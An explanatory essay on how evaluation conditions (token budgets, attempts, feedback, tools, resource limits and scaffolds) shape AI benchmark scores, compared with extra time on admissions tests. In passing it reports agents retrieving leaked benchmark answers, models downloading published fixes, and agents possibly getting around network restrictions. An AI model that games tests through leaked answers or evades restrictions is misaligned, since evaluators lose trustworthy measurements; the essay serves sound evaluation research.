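Speed is part of what a typing test should measure, and the same would be true of a test of whether a model can block a cyberattack while it is happening. Admissions tests, by contrast, have time limits for practicality and efficiency, and speed should play only a minor role in an SAT score, according to *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance* (Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2005). Psychometricians generally treat speed and reasoning as separate abilities with little or no correlation, according to *The LSAT, Law School Exams and Meritocracy* (Henderson, 2004). If they are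 right, a tight time limit on a reasoning test makes the score depend partly on speed, which the test isn't meant to measure.

Educational Testing Service, which helped develop the SAT, checks whether test takers have enough time by counting how many finish. It considers a test unspeeded if nearly everyone answers at least 75 percent of the questions and 80 percent of test takers reach the last one. The SAT met this standard, but a test could also meet it if most students reached the end by rushing. Counting how many of a model's runs hit the token limit has the same weakness, because a model that has been told its token budget may submit a hasty answer just before the limit.

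### Extra time on admissions tests

In research published in 1988, Willingham and colleagues compared the admissions-test scores of students with disabilities with the grades they later earned. According to the National Research Council, most accommodated scores were roughly comparable with standard ones, but scores from tests taken with extra time were the major exception. Students typically had up to 12 hours for an SAT that normally took about 3. Those with learning disabilities then earned lower college grades than their scores predicted, and the shortfall grew with the amount of extra time. Their college grades were in line with their high-school grades, so the most likely explanation is that the extra time had inflated their SAT scores.

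In *The Predictive Validity of the Scholastic Aptitude Test for Disabled Students*, Braun, Kaplan and Ragosta (1986) analysed data on almost 1,000 students who took the SAT with extra time. In every group except students with hearing impairments, SAT scores tended to predict higher college grades than the students earned. Combining SAT scores with high-school grades gave good predictions on average, but only because predictions that were too high for the strongest third of students offset predictions that were too low for the weakest third.

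The Council says that later studies of the SAT, the ACT and the law-school admission test (LSAT) reached similar conclusions, though the results of one are less clear. In *Predictive Validity of SAT I Reasoning Test for Test-Takers with Learning Disabilities*, Laitusis, Mandinach and Camara (2002) used SAT scores and high-school grades together for a small sample. Their predictions were about right for men but too low for women.

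The LSAT evidence is stronger. *Predictive Validity of Accommodated LSAT Scores* (Thornton, Reese and Pashley, 2002) used five years of data from 168 law schools. Scores earned with extra time predicted higher first-year grades than the students got, while scores earned with other accommodations in standard time predicted grades comparably to scores earned without accommodations. Since both groups had accommodations, having a disability can't by itself explain the difference, although the two groups may have had different disabilities.

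The grades may also be part of the cause. At two law schools, Henderson found that the LSAT predicted grades on timed in-class exams fairly well, but predicted grades on take-home exams and papers only weakly. A student could therefore reason as well as an extra-time score suggests and still get lower grades, because law-school exams reward speed too. A later report by the Law School Admission Council, quoted in the forum post *LSAC Reports on Accommodated Test-taking*, found that undergraduate grades also overpredicted the law-school grades of students who had extra time on the LSAT. Willingham and colleagues found the opposite with high-school grades. The report's finding suggests that something about law school lowered these students' grades, unless they had also earned their undergraduate grades with extra time.

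Other confounds affect all these studies. Students who get the most time may have the most severe disabilities, and poor support at college can lower their grades. The evidence that extra time inflated scores is therefore good for the 12-hour SAT but weaker for smaller extensions.

Assigning time at random avoids many of these problems. Mandinach and colleagues did this with 1,929 high-school students, 264 of whom had a learning disability or an attention disorder. Some had standard time, some had time and a half with a separate limit for each section, and others had time and a half or double time as a single block.

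Among students without disabilities, those in the middle ability group scored about 43 points higher on SAT mathematics when they had time and a half and separate section limits. Students in the lowest group gained nothing, presumably because they didn't know how to solve the problems they missed. Double time was no better than time and a half, but the double-time group also had no section limits, so we can't separate the two effects. Students with disabilities in the higher-scoring group gained about 50 points on the verbal sections, but the sample was too small for the result to be statistically significant.

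Many students left the extra time unused. Students without disabilities who had a block of 180 minutes for sections that normally take 120 used only 133 on average.

### Larger token budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026) is the most systematic comparison of token budgets so far. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used the same scaffold to test three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five main benchmarks.

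Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. Whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised its earlier work and continued from the summary (context compaction). The model could submit up to 999 answers, but a separate model ended the run after three equivalent answers in a row. Each model had ten runs per task. In five, the feedback after each answer showed whether it was right (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other five, the feedback confirmed only that the system had saved the answer.

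| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
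| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain equals only 1.4 of its 12 tasks. The TerminalBench gain probably understates what a larger budget can do. That benchmark limits time instead of tokens, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated how many tokens their own models had used within the time limit. The 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit, 3.3 hours, but the median task allows only 15 minutes.

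McFadyen and colleagues also plotted each model's score against the tokens it used, and checked whether the curve was still rising at the end. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the typical budget. On TerminalBench, all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six levelled off before 5 million tokens when they had no feedback. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern.

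"Still improving" here means a gain of at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. This is a low threshold. Each model had 430 TerminalBench runs with feedback and 430 without, so two successes during the last doubling in either set would be enough to meet it. On FrontierMath, with 60 runs in each set, one would be enough.

Newer models improved mainly by solving tasks that older ones couldn't, and by solving them more consistently from run to run. Among tasks they could solve, newer models used fewer tokens on TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but token use didn't change significantly on the other two benchmarks. As with the SAT students, a larger budget mostly helped those that could make use of it. An evaluator who keeps an old, small budget for consistency may therefore miss much of the progress between models.

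### More attempts and feedback

A larger budget also lets a model make more attempts, so the gains in the table don't come only from longer work. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it wasn't.

The next table shows how much scores rose between the first submission and the best one. It also compares one long run with ten short runs with the same total number of tokens. For HealthBench, which gives partial credit, the figures are the share of runs that reached a score of 0.38.

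| Benchmark | Gain from more attempts, no feedback | Gain from more attempts, with feedback | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| HealthBench Hard | 12.7 | 15.7 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. Most of the benefit from extra attempts came within three or four submissions on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, but within 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam.

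The scoring rule affects all these figures. Even when models received no feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, including one it later replaced with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

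Splitting a budget into ten short runs can raise the score without making the model more reliable, because the ten runs count as a success if any one of them succeeds. Trying several wordings of a question can have the same effect. The newest models benefited least from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

An evaluator should therefore treat more tokens, more attempts and feedback as three separate format changes:

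- **More tokens** are the closest to extra time. They resemble an accommodation if the claim is about what a model can do when nobody is in a hurry, and a modification if it is about how efficiently the model works.
- **More attempts** resemble an accommodation if only the last answer counts, because the model is then just checking its work, as a student might before handing in an exam. If any correct answer counts, they are a modification for most claims. Someone who relies on the model needs it to know which of its answers to give.
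- **Feedback** is usually a modification, because it does the work of judging whether an answer is right. Answers to the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with feedback and 999 attempts could try all but one of them.

These judgements change when the real task provides the same help. A mathematician with a proof checker finds out whether a proof is valid, and a burglar finds out whether a key fits, so tests of these tasks should provide that feedback. Programmers can run tests too, but the feedback on SWE-Bench Pro came from the tests that decided the score, which is more help than someone fixing a new bug would normally have.

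An evaluator can find out which change raised a score by making the changes one at a time. They can first raise the token budget while allowing only one submission, then allow more submissions and score the last one, and finally add feedback.

### Memory and computing power

Evaluators can also change the conditions without noticing. Anthropic's engineers found that their Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match those on the official leaderboard, although the tasks were the same. Their system shut down a task's software environment the moment it used more memory than the benchmark specified, while the leaderboard's system let it go over the limit briefly.

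Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that used the same model, scaffold and tasks under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specified limits to no limits. Failures caused by the computing system fell from 5.8 percent of tasks under strict limits to 2.1 percent with three times the specified resources, and to 0.5 percent with no limits. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than under strict limits.

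The score didn't change significantly until the model had about three times the specified resources, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than crashes fell, because the model could use methods that need a lot of memory. For example, one task asks for a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing a large set of standard packages, which exhausts the memory under tight limits before they have written any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory.

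Raising resources up to about three times the specified amount looks like an accommodation, because it mostly removes crashes that have little to do with skill. Raising them further favours models that solve problems with heavy software. This is a modification if the benchmark is meant to reward solutions that use few resources, and in any case the scores are no longer comparable with those from tighter limits.

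Anthropic recommends choosing a range of resources within which scores differ by no more than noise. However, scores varied by almost 2 points within the moderate range, so an evaluator trying to distinguish two models 2 points apart would need a smaller equivalence margin or the same setting for both. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leads of less than 3 points unless the settings are known to match. Resources had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points.

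### Which budget to match

The choice of budget can decide which of two models ranks higher. Suppose models A and B get these scores:

| Tokens per task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40% | 25% |
| 1 million | 48% | 45% |
| 10 million | 52% | 61% |

Model A is ahead at 1 million tokens and Model B is ahead at 10 million, so a leaderboard with only one budget would show only one of them ahead. A curve of score against budget shows both results and whether either model is still improving. If a model's curve is still rising at the largest budget, its score there is only a lower bound on what it can do. This is particularly important when claiming that a model is not dangerous.

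The evaluator can plot a curve without separate runs at every budget by recording when each success occurred in one set of long runs. This works only if the model would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. Mandinach and colleagues describe an experiment in which students without disabilities benefited from extra time when told to work carefully, but not when told to work at their normal rate. A model that knows it has 10 million tokens may similarly spend the first million exploring. If models know their budgets, the evaluator should check a few points on the curve with separate runs.

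An evaluator who can report only one number has to decide what to hold equal. Suppose model A costs $1 per million tokens and processes 1 million tokens an hour, while model B costs $10 per million tokens but processes 10 million an hour.

| What is equal | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | 52% | 61% |
| $10 | 52% | 45% |
| One hour | 48% | 61% |

**Matching tokens** suits comparisons between successive models, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend doing this over a wide range of budgets. The method is not fully neutral, because models divide text into tokens differently and the total includes everything a model rereads. On SWE-Bench Pro, McFadyen and colleagues equated 250 turns with about 16 million tokens, or 64,000 per turn. A model could use at most 16,000 of those for reasoning in each turn, so most of the budget probably went to rereading earlier work.

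**Matching cost** is useful for buyers and for estimating what a criminal with a given amount of money could do. Because prices change, the evaluator should also record the tokens used so that anyone can recalculate the comparison later.

**Matching time** suits tasks with real deadlines and some comparisons with people. It is the hardest to reproduce, because a model may get less done in an hour when the provider's servers are busy. Anthropic's engineers noticed that scores varied with the time of day but did not measure the effect formally.

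Matching a new test to an old one also requires knowing the old limits, which published sources often omit. Of 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token limit and 28 did not state how many answers a model could submit. In those cases the evaluator has to rerun the old model under the new conditions, if it is still available.

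## Allowing or removing tools

A tool can change a test in four ways, and a single tool may do several of them at once:

- **Doing the target skill.** If a question asks how many atoms a molecule has, a program that counts atoms does all the work.
- **Removing an irrelevant burden.** On a question about reaction rates, the same model might use a calculator for arithmetic that the test isn't meant to measure.
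- **Adding a new access skill.** The model has to notice that a tool would help, call it in the right format and make use of the result.
- **Exposing the answer.** A search engine may lead the model to a web page with the benchmark's questions and answer key.

A higher score with tools could come from any of these except the third, which tends to lower scores. As with the dictionary in the spelling test, the gain alone doesn't show whether the test still measures the same skill. To find out, evaluators need control conditions that separate the effects.

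### An experiment with working and empty tools

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on questions about molecules, graphs (networks of points and links), written music, financial tables and mathematics. Each question came in five wordings that asked for the same thing.

In the main tool condition, a model could write a line of text calling a program, and the software then added the program's report to the conversation. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared this plain-text tool loop with several other conditions on the same questions. Here are the average scores of two of the models on molecules:

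| Condition | What the model gets | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | No tools and no room to reason | 43% | 52% |
| Reasoning | Room to reason, but no tools | 52% | 57% |
| Working tools | Programs that it can call | 92% | 75% |
| Empty tools | The same tools, which always reply "no information" | 44% | 51% |
| Supplied results | The program's report in the prompt, with no need to call | 99% | 98% |

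Empty tools gave no benefit, so the gain came from the information in the reports. Phi-4 used that information almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, but scored 23 points lower when it had to retrieve the information with tools. Its score with working tools therefore depends heavily on its ability to retrieve information. The two highest scores in each column are poor measures of chemistry ability, because they come mostly from programs that answer the questions outright.

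Tools could also lower scores. In music, the program for counting bars was right 99 percent of the time, and models scored higher with it. The program for identifying the key was right only 63 percent of the time, and scores on those questions fell by 4 to 10 points. In tables and mathematics, the tools returned values that the model still had to combine. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55 percent on tables when it reasoned without tools, 22 percent with working tools and 19 percent with empty ones, so most of the drop came from the tool loop itself. Four of the models often kept calling the empty tools until they ran out of calls.

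### Why tools made rankings less stable

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski mainly wanted to know whether tools make comparisons between models more stable. For each pair of models, they calculated the difference in accuracy under each wording and subtracted the smallest difference from the largest to get the pair's spread. For example, if model A leads model B by 10 points under one wording and trails by 7 under another, the spread is 17 points.

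In the molecules domain, the median spread was 17 points with the plain-text tool loop and 2 points with the results supplied. Four of the 15 model pairs switched order, with each model leading by more than 5 points in at least one wording. Four pairs also switched order in music and two in mathematics, but none did in any domain when the models reasoned without tools.

The tools returned the same reports under every wording, but the models didn't always call them. One question asked for the number of heavy atoms in a molecule. Qwen3-8B called the tool under four wordings and answered correctly each time. Under the fifth, it tried to count the atoms without the tool and got the answer wrong.

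A model's accuracy with tools depends on how often it calls them and how accurate it is when it does:

accuracy = *a*₀ + *c*(*a*₁ − *a*₀)

Here *c* is the share of runs with at least one call, *a*₁ is the accuracy in those runs and *a*₀ is the accuracy in the others. Suppose models A and B are both right 98 percent of the time after a call and 50 percent of the time without one, and each is tested under two wordings. B calls in 75 percent of runs under both wordings and scores 86 percent each time. A calls in 90 percent of runs under the first wording and 60 percent under the second, so its score falls from 93 percent to 79 percent. A therefore beats B by 7 points under the first wording and loses by 7 under the second, although neither model's ability to use the reports has changed.

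The molecule results fit this pattern closely. After calling a tool, models were right 97 to 100 percent of the time under every wording, and differences in call frequency accounted for 94 percent of the variation in the gaps between models. That share was 75 percent on graphs, 57 percent in music and less than 10 percent in tables and mathematics, where a call did not determine the answer. The formula can't measure how much a call helps on a given question, because a model may call tools on questions that were already easier or harder.

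A further experiment supports the explanation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski made half of the molecule reports wrong, three models called the tools about as often as before, and call frequency still varied with the wording. But the spread was no longer detectably wider with tools than for direct answers, presumably because calling the tools had become less useful.

### The interface and the way software reads answers

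Many models learn a particular format for calling tools during training. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested three models with an interface that used this native format, the models called a tool in every molecule run. Relative to direct answers, the plain-text loop had widened the spread in 10 of 12 comparisons between these models, but the native interface widened it in none. A second plain-text description of the tools also removed the widening in a slightly different group of three models, but a third description left 9 of 12 comparisons wider.

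The native interface helped less elsewhere. It reduced the number of wider comparisons from four of nine to one on graphs, and from six to four on tables. On tables, Mistral-Small-24B called tools through it in 28 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the wording. Evaluators should normally use the native interface, since most products call tools that way, but they still need to check how often each model calls tools.

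Instructions about the answer's format can also discourage tool calls. One wording asked for only the option letter, and some models apparently treated this as an instruction to answer immediately. Llama-3.1-8B's call frequency on graphs varied by 69 percentage points with such instructions and by 9 after the researchers removed them.

Allowing tools in a test may also require a new way to read the answer. Some multiple-choice evaluations don't let the model write a reply and instead take the option letter with the highest probability as the first token. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared this method with reading the letter after the text "ANSWER:". Without any tools, the answer line narrowed the spread in 36 of 45 comparisons on graphs and cut the median spread from 25 points to 5. It made little difference in molecules and music. An evaluator who introduces tools and an answer line together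 could therefore credit the tools with an improvement that came from the answer line.

These results come from fairly small models, and on molecules and graphs the programs came from the same software libraries as the answer key. The experiment provides little evidence about how models choose among many tools or write complicated queries. Larger models may call tools more consistently. Qwen3 models with 14 billion or more parameters called them under almost every wording, but the older Qwen2.5-72B, despite its size, varied more than any other model. The 17-point spread also depends on the five wordings used. Testing three of the models on five more wordings nearly tripled the typical spread on molecules.

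### Finding the answers online

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied agents that search the web before answering. They used six medical benchmarks and distinguished three levels of leakage:

1. **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include addresses that point to the benchmark or to sites that host datasets and exam questions. Software looks for known patterns in the addresses.
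2. **Question context.** The agent retrieves the question's wording or source passage, but not the answer. Software measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
3. **Explicit answer.** The agent retrieves both the question and its answer. A separate model judges whether the page gives the answer away.

People who checked the third detector's results on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, agreed with about 95 percent of its findings. On the smaller Medbullets benchmark, it found 83 percent of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

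The main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, found explicit answers to 24 percent of the questions from MedMCQA, an older benchmark based on Indian entrance exams, compared with about 3 percent on MedQA and 1 percent on the newer MedXpertQA. The first level of leakage was much more common, but it wasn't consistently associated with higher scores, so evaluators shouldn't treat every visit to a dataset site as cheating.

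Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4 percent. This matches the gap in their results on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall and 20.8 percent on the questions with no sign of leakage. But those questions may have been harder. The detector found explicit answers to only three of the 149, so even if the agent would have missed all three without the leak, its score would have fallen by only 2 points.

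On MedMCQA, the same comparison would suggest that leakage lowered the score. The agent got 87.3 percent overall and 90.2 percent on questions with no sign of leakage, even though it usually answered correctly after finding an explicit answer. Comparing scores on different sets of questions is therefore a poor way to estimate how much leakage inflates a score.

An agent may also find an answer it didn't need. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97 percent with search off and 99 percent with search on, so leakage could have raised its score on this benchmark only slightly.

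Restricting the agent to reputable sources doesn't always prevent leakage. Valyu Deep Research found no explicit answers to the same 100 questions, possibly because it searches curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical papers. But its leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from papers in that database.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) points out that a benchmark's makers can't certify that it is free of leakage, because leakage depends on what a particular model did in a particular run. Switching off internet access doesn't always prevent it. In a coding test, for example, the project's version history may contain the correct fix.

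### Testing where a correct answer came from

A more direct test is to plant an answer and see whether the model's reply follows it. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, did this with 135 questions from HotpotQA, which asks models to combine facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question under three conditions:

- **Clean.** The model could use only the sources that the benchmark allows.
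- **Correct answer supplied.** One source also contained a sentence with the correct answer.
- **Incorrect answer supplied.** The same source contained the same sentence, but with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

The model had to look up the sources itself. Luo and Peng presented them in four ways, including as search results and as stored memories, so each score below covers 540 runs.

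| Model | Clean | Correct answer supplied | Incorrect answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Scores were 19.1 to 25.9 points higher with the correct planted answer than with the incorrect one, so the models were relying on the answer itself rather than benefiting from any extra sentence. This gap overstates inflation because it includes the harm done by the incorrect answer. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gained 18 points from the correct answer and lost 8 from the incorrect one, and only the 18-point gain is inflation.

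Leaked answers can also hide a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points in the clean condition, but trailed by 0.6 points when both had access to the correct answer. The 0.6-point difference is well within the margin of error, so the two models were indistinguishable when both had the answer.

In another version with 36 questions, Luo and Peng split the answer across two sources, neither of which was enough alone. Two models still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher with the correct answer than with the incorrect one. A detector that looked for a single source matching both the question and the model's answer no longer worked, so an evaluator who checks pages one at a time could miss this kind of leak.

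The audit used one benchmark and models with at most 32 billion parameters. It measured what happens when an answer is available, not how often agents find one on the real web. An evaluator would need to combine its results with a count of actual leaks.

### One model with and without tools

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, scored 56.3 percent on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 64.7 percent with them, according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

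The model scored 8.4 points higher on these questions when it had tools, but this difference doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking up facts, calculating or working for longer. It is also a net figure, so the tools may have helped on more than 8.4 percent of questions and hurt on others.

The setup for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much can change between two such scores. According to the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*, the version with tools gave the model web search, code execution and up to 3 million tokens. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and had another model review the transcripts. It marked an answer wrong if the review confirmed that the model had retrieved it from such a source. This prevents leaks from raising the score, but it could understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those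 questions anyway.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 gained more from tools than Opus 5 did. Its score rose from 42.7 percent without tools to 60.0 percent with them, according to DeepSeek's figures on *HLE With Tools*, a page that collects published scores. Tools cut Opus 5's lead from 13.6 points to 4.7. Perhaps search makes up for some of the knowledge the DeepSeek model lacks. But DeepSeek's published results don't specify the tools, so the smaller gap could also come from better tools or weaker protection against leaks.

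### From control conditions to one series or two

An evaluator who adds tools to a benchmark, or removes them, can work through four steps.

**1. Choose the control conditions.** Run the same questions without tools, with working tools, with empty tools and with the tools' results supplied in the prompt. Keep the token budget, answer format and scoring the same. These comparisons separate the main effects:

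| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Supplied results minus no tools | The value of the information |
| Supplied results minus working tools | The points lost because the model had to obtain the information itself |
| No tools minus empty tools | The cost of the tool loop when it provides nothing useful |

Web search has no single result to supply, so the evaluator can give every model the same saved pages. If the scores will be used to rank models, the evaluator needs to test each condition with several prompt wordings.

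**2. Evaluators should log every call**, including which tool the model called, the inputs it sent, the response, and whether the software rejected the call. They should also record whether the run ended because the model answered or because it reached a limit, then calculate how often each model called tools under each wording. This rate can miss changes, because a model may call tools equally often under two wordings but on different questions.

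**3. Source inspection.** The evaluator should save the pages and files that the model opened, search them for the questions and answers, and have a person check the suspicious cases. As Angulo and colleagues argue, telling the model not to look for answers is not enough, because this relies on the model following the instruction. A capable agent may also get around network restrictions, so the evaluator should monitor network traffic separately. If an answer leaked, the evaluator can block the source and rerun the question instead of marking it wrong.

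Scores with and without tools should go in separate series unless evidence shows that they support the same claim. They can be combined only if the tools affect only access skills, no answers leaked, and any difference in scores lies within the equivalence margin. If a tool does part of the target skill, the scores need separate series even if their averages match.

A claim about a product that includes tools should rest on the series with tools. The evaluator should still start a new series after a major change to those tools, such as adding web search to a product that had only a calculator. Each series also has to use the same questions. *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other sites for often mixing scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only questions, which would make a comparison unfair even if every model had the same tools.

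## Changing the scaffold

An AI agent's scaffold, the software around the model, affects every run, so anyone who wants to rank the models themselves has to find out how much the scaffold contributes to each score.

### What a scaffold does during a run

On a coding task, a run usually goes through these steps, and the designer's choices at each one can raise or lower the score:

1. The scaffold builds a prompt from instructions, tool descriptions, the task and the history so far. If it leaves out something relevant, the model has to find it again.
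2. The model replies, and the scaffold looks for an action in the reply. One of the scaffolds supplied with τ-bench, a test of simulated customer service, ends the run if the action is badly formatted. Another tolerates the same mistake.
3. The scaffold carries out the action and reports the result. If a command fails, it may retry or just pass on the error.
4. When the history gets too long, the scaffold has to make room. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, summarises older steps. The much simpler mini-SWE-agent doesn't, so the run stops once the history no longer fits in the model's context.
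5. Some scaffolds check the work before submitting it, for example by rejecting an empty answer.
6. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens.

Many of these choices affect whether the model gives an answer at all. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agents answered than in how well the agents did on questions answered in common. Much of the difference therefore had little to do with medical skill.

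A scaffold can also do the work that a test is meant to measure. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which an agent is supposed to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit a clean file. The benchmark's scaffold itself retried failed requests, removed the duplicates and submitted the file. On one task, the submitted files were identical every time across seven models from three providers.

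When the models had to do all of this themselves, four got perfect scores on the same task, GPT-4o got 40 percent and two got zero. But the new arrangement also added an access skill, because the models had to write out the whole cleaned file. Llama-3.3-70B could fetch most of the records when the scaffold wrote the file, but submitted nothing usable when it had to write the file itself. Its zero is therefore poor evidence of how well it handles an unreliable service.

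### Scaffold effects and rerun noise

Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, when it ran in a standardised scaffold called SEAL, and 55.4 percent when it ran in Claude Code. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took these figures from a leaderboard kept by a software vendor. The public version has 731 tasks, so chance alone would rarely produce a 9.5-point gap, but the two runs may also have differed in token budget or other settings.

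*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) collects leaderboard results for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 percent with the Claude Code scaffold and 76.4 percent with Meta-Harness. Among the 20 models with results from at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 percentage points. These comparisons weren't controlled, because each team chose its own prompts and software versions.

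In smaller tests, it is hard to tell a scaffold's effect from ordinary variation between runs. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues gave three models the same 15 τ-bench tasks in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds:

| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| Act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
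| ReAct | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

GPT-4o's score varied by 0.267, or four tasks, across scaffolds. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same tool-calling scaffold raised its score from 0.733 to 0.867, or two tasks. No model's scores differed significantly between its best and worst scaffolds. ReAct came last for all three models, which suggests a real effect, but the other differences could easily be noise.

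In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used reruns more systematically. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and a third scaffold, OpenCode, and reran every model with nothing changed. Their main benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs and feature requests from real Python projects. They analysed its 45 hardest tasks separately from the 445 others they could score. They also cut off internet access because, in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the published fix in 71 percent of their attempts.

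No scaffold was consistently best. On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the result on a median of 13 percent of tasks, the same as rerunning with the same scaffold. On the larger set, Liu and Han could show that eight of twelve differences between two scaffolds were smaller than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

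A few pairings showed large effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because some of its replies hit the length limit and OpenCode didn't let it continue them. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent over two runs. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

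Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar result with different scaffolds. Two models ran in three scaffolds on 50 tasks, and each model's scores differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds. Tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, so a token limit could easily have made the score differences larger.

Liu and Han may have found only small differences partly because the models had memorised some of the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns that the benchmark is increasingly contaminated, and a model that remembers a fix may depend less on its scaffold. Liu and Han did find similarly small differences on spreadsheet and data analysis tasks, but they tested only one model on those.

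### Other settings that can look like scaffold effects

Two teams can use the same scaffold and still get different scores. Epoch AI, which runs many benchmarks, found that four software libraries each used a different prompt for GPQA Diamond, and that their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. (Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are.) When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent, but with only 198 questions the differences weren't statistically significant.

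The connection to the model can matter much more. Many companies host the same open model, and Epoch AI found that some cut replies short or returned errors that counted as wrong answers. At one provider, the setting for how much gpt-oss should reason didn't reach the model, so it performed the same at all three levels. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the standard one.

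Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most important part of the test setup for agents, especially for weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

An evaluator who wants to measure a scaffold's effect should keep the provider, interface and token budget the same. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, software environments and token limits together in February 2026, and scores rose significantly, according to the change log on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the rise came from the scaffold. Epoch AI reran key models under the new conditions and now leaves the old results out of its default graph.

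The way a scaffold connects to a benchmark can also affect scores. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a complete one. A very low score in an unfamiliar scaffold is therefore a reason to check the connection before blaming the model or the scaffold.

### How generalizability theory separates models from scaffolds

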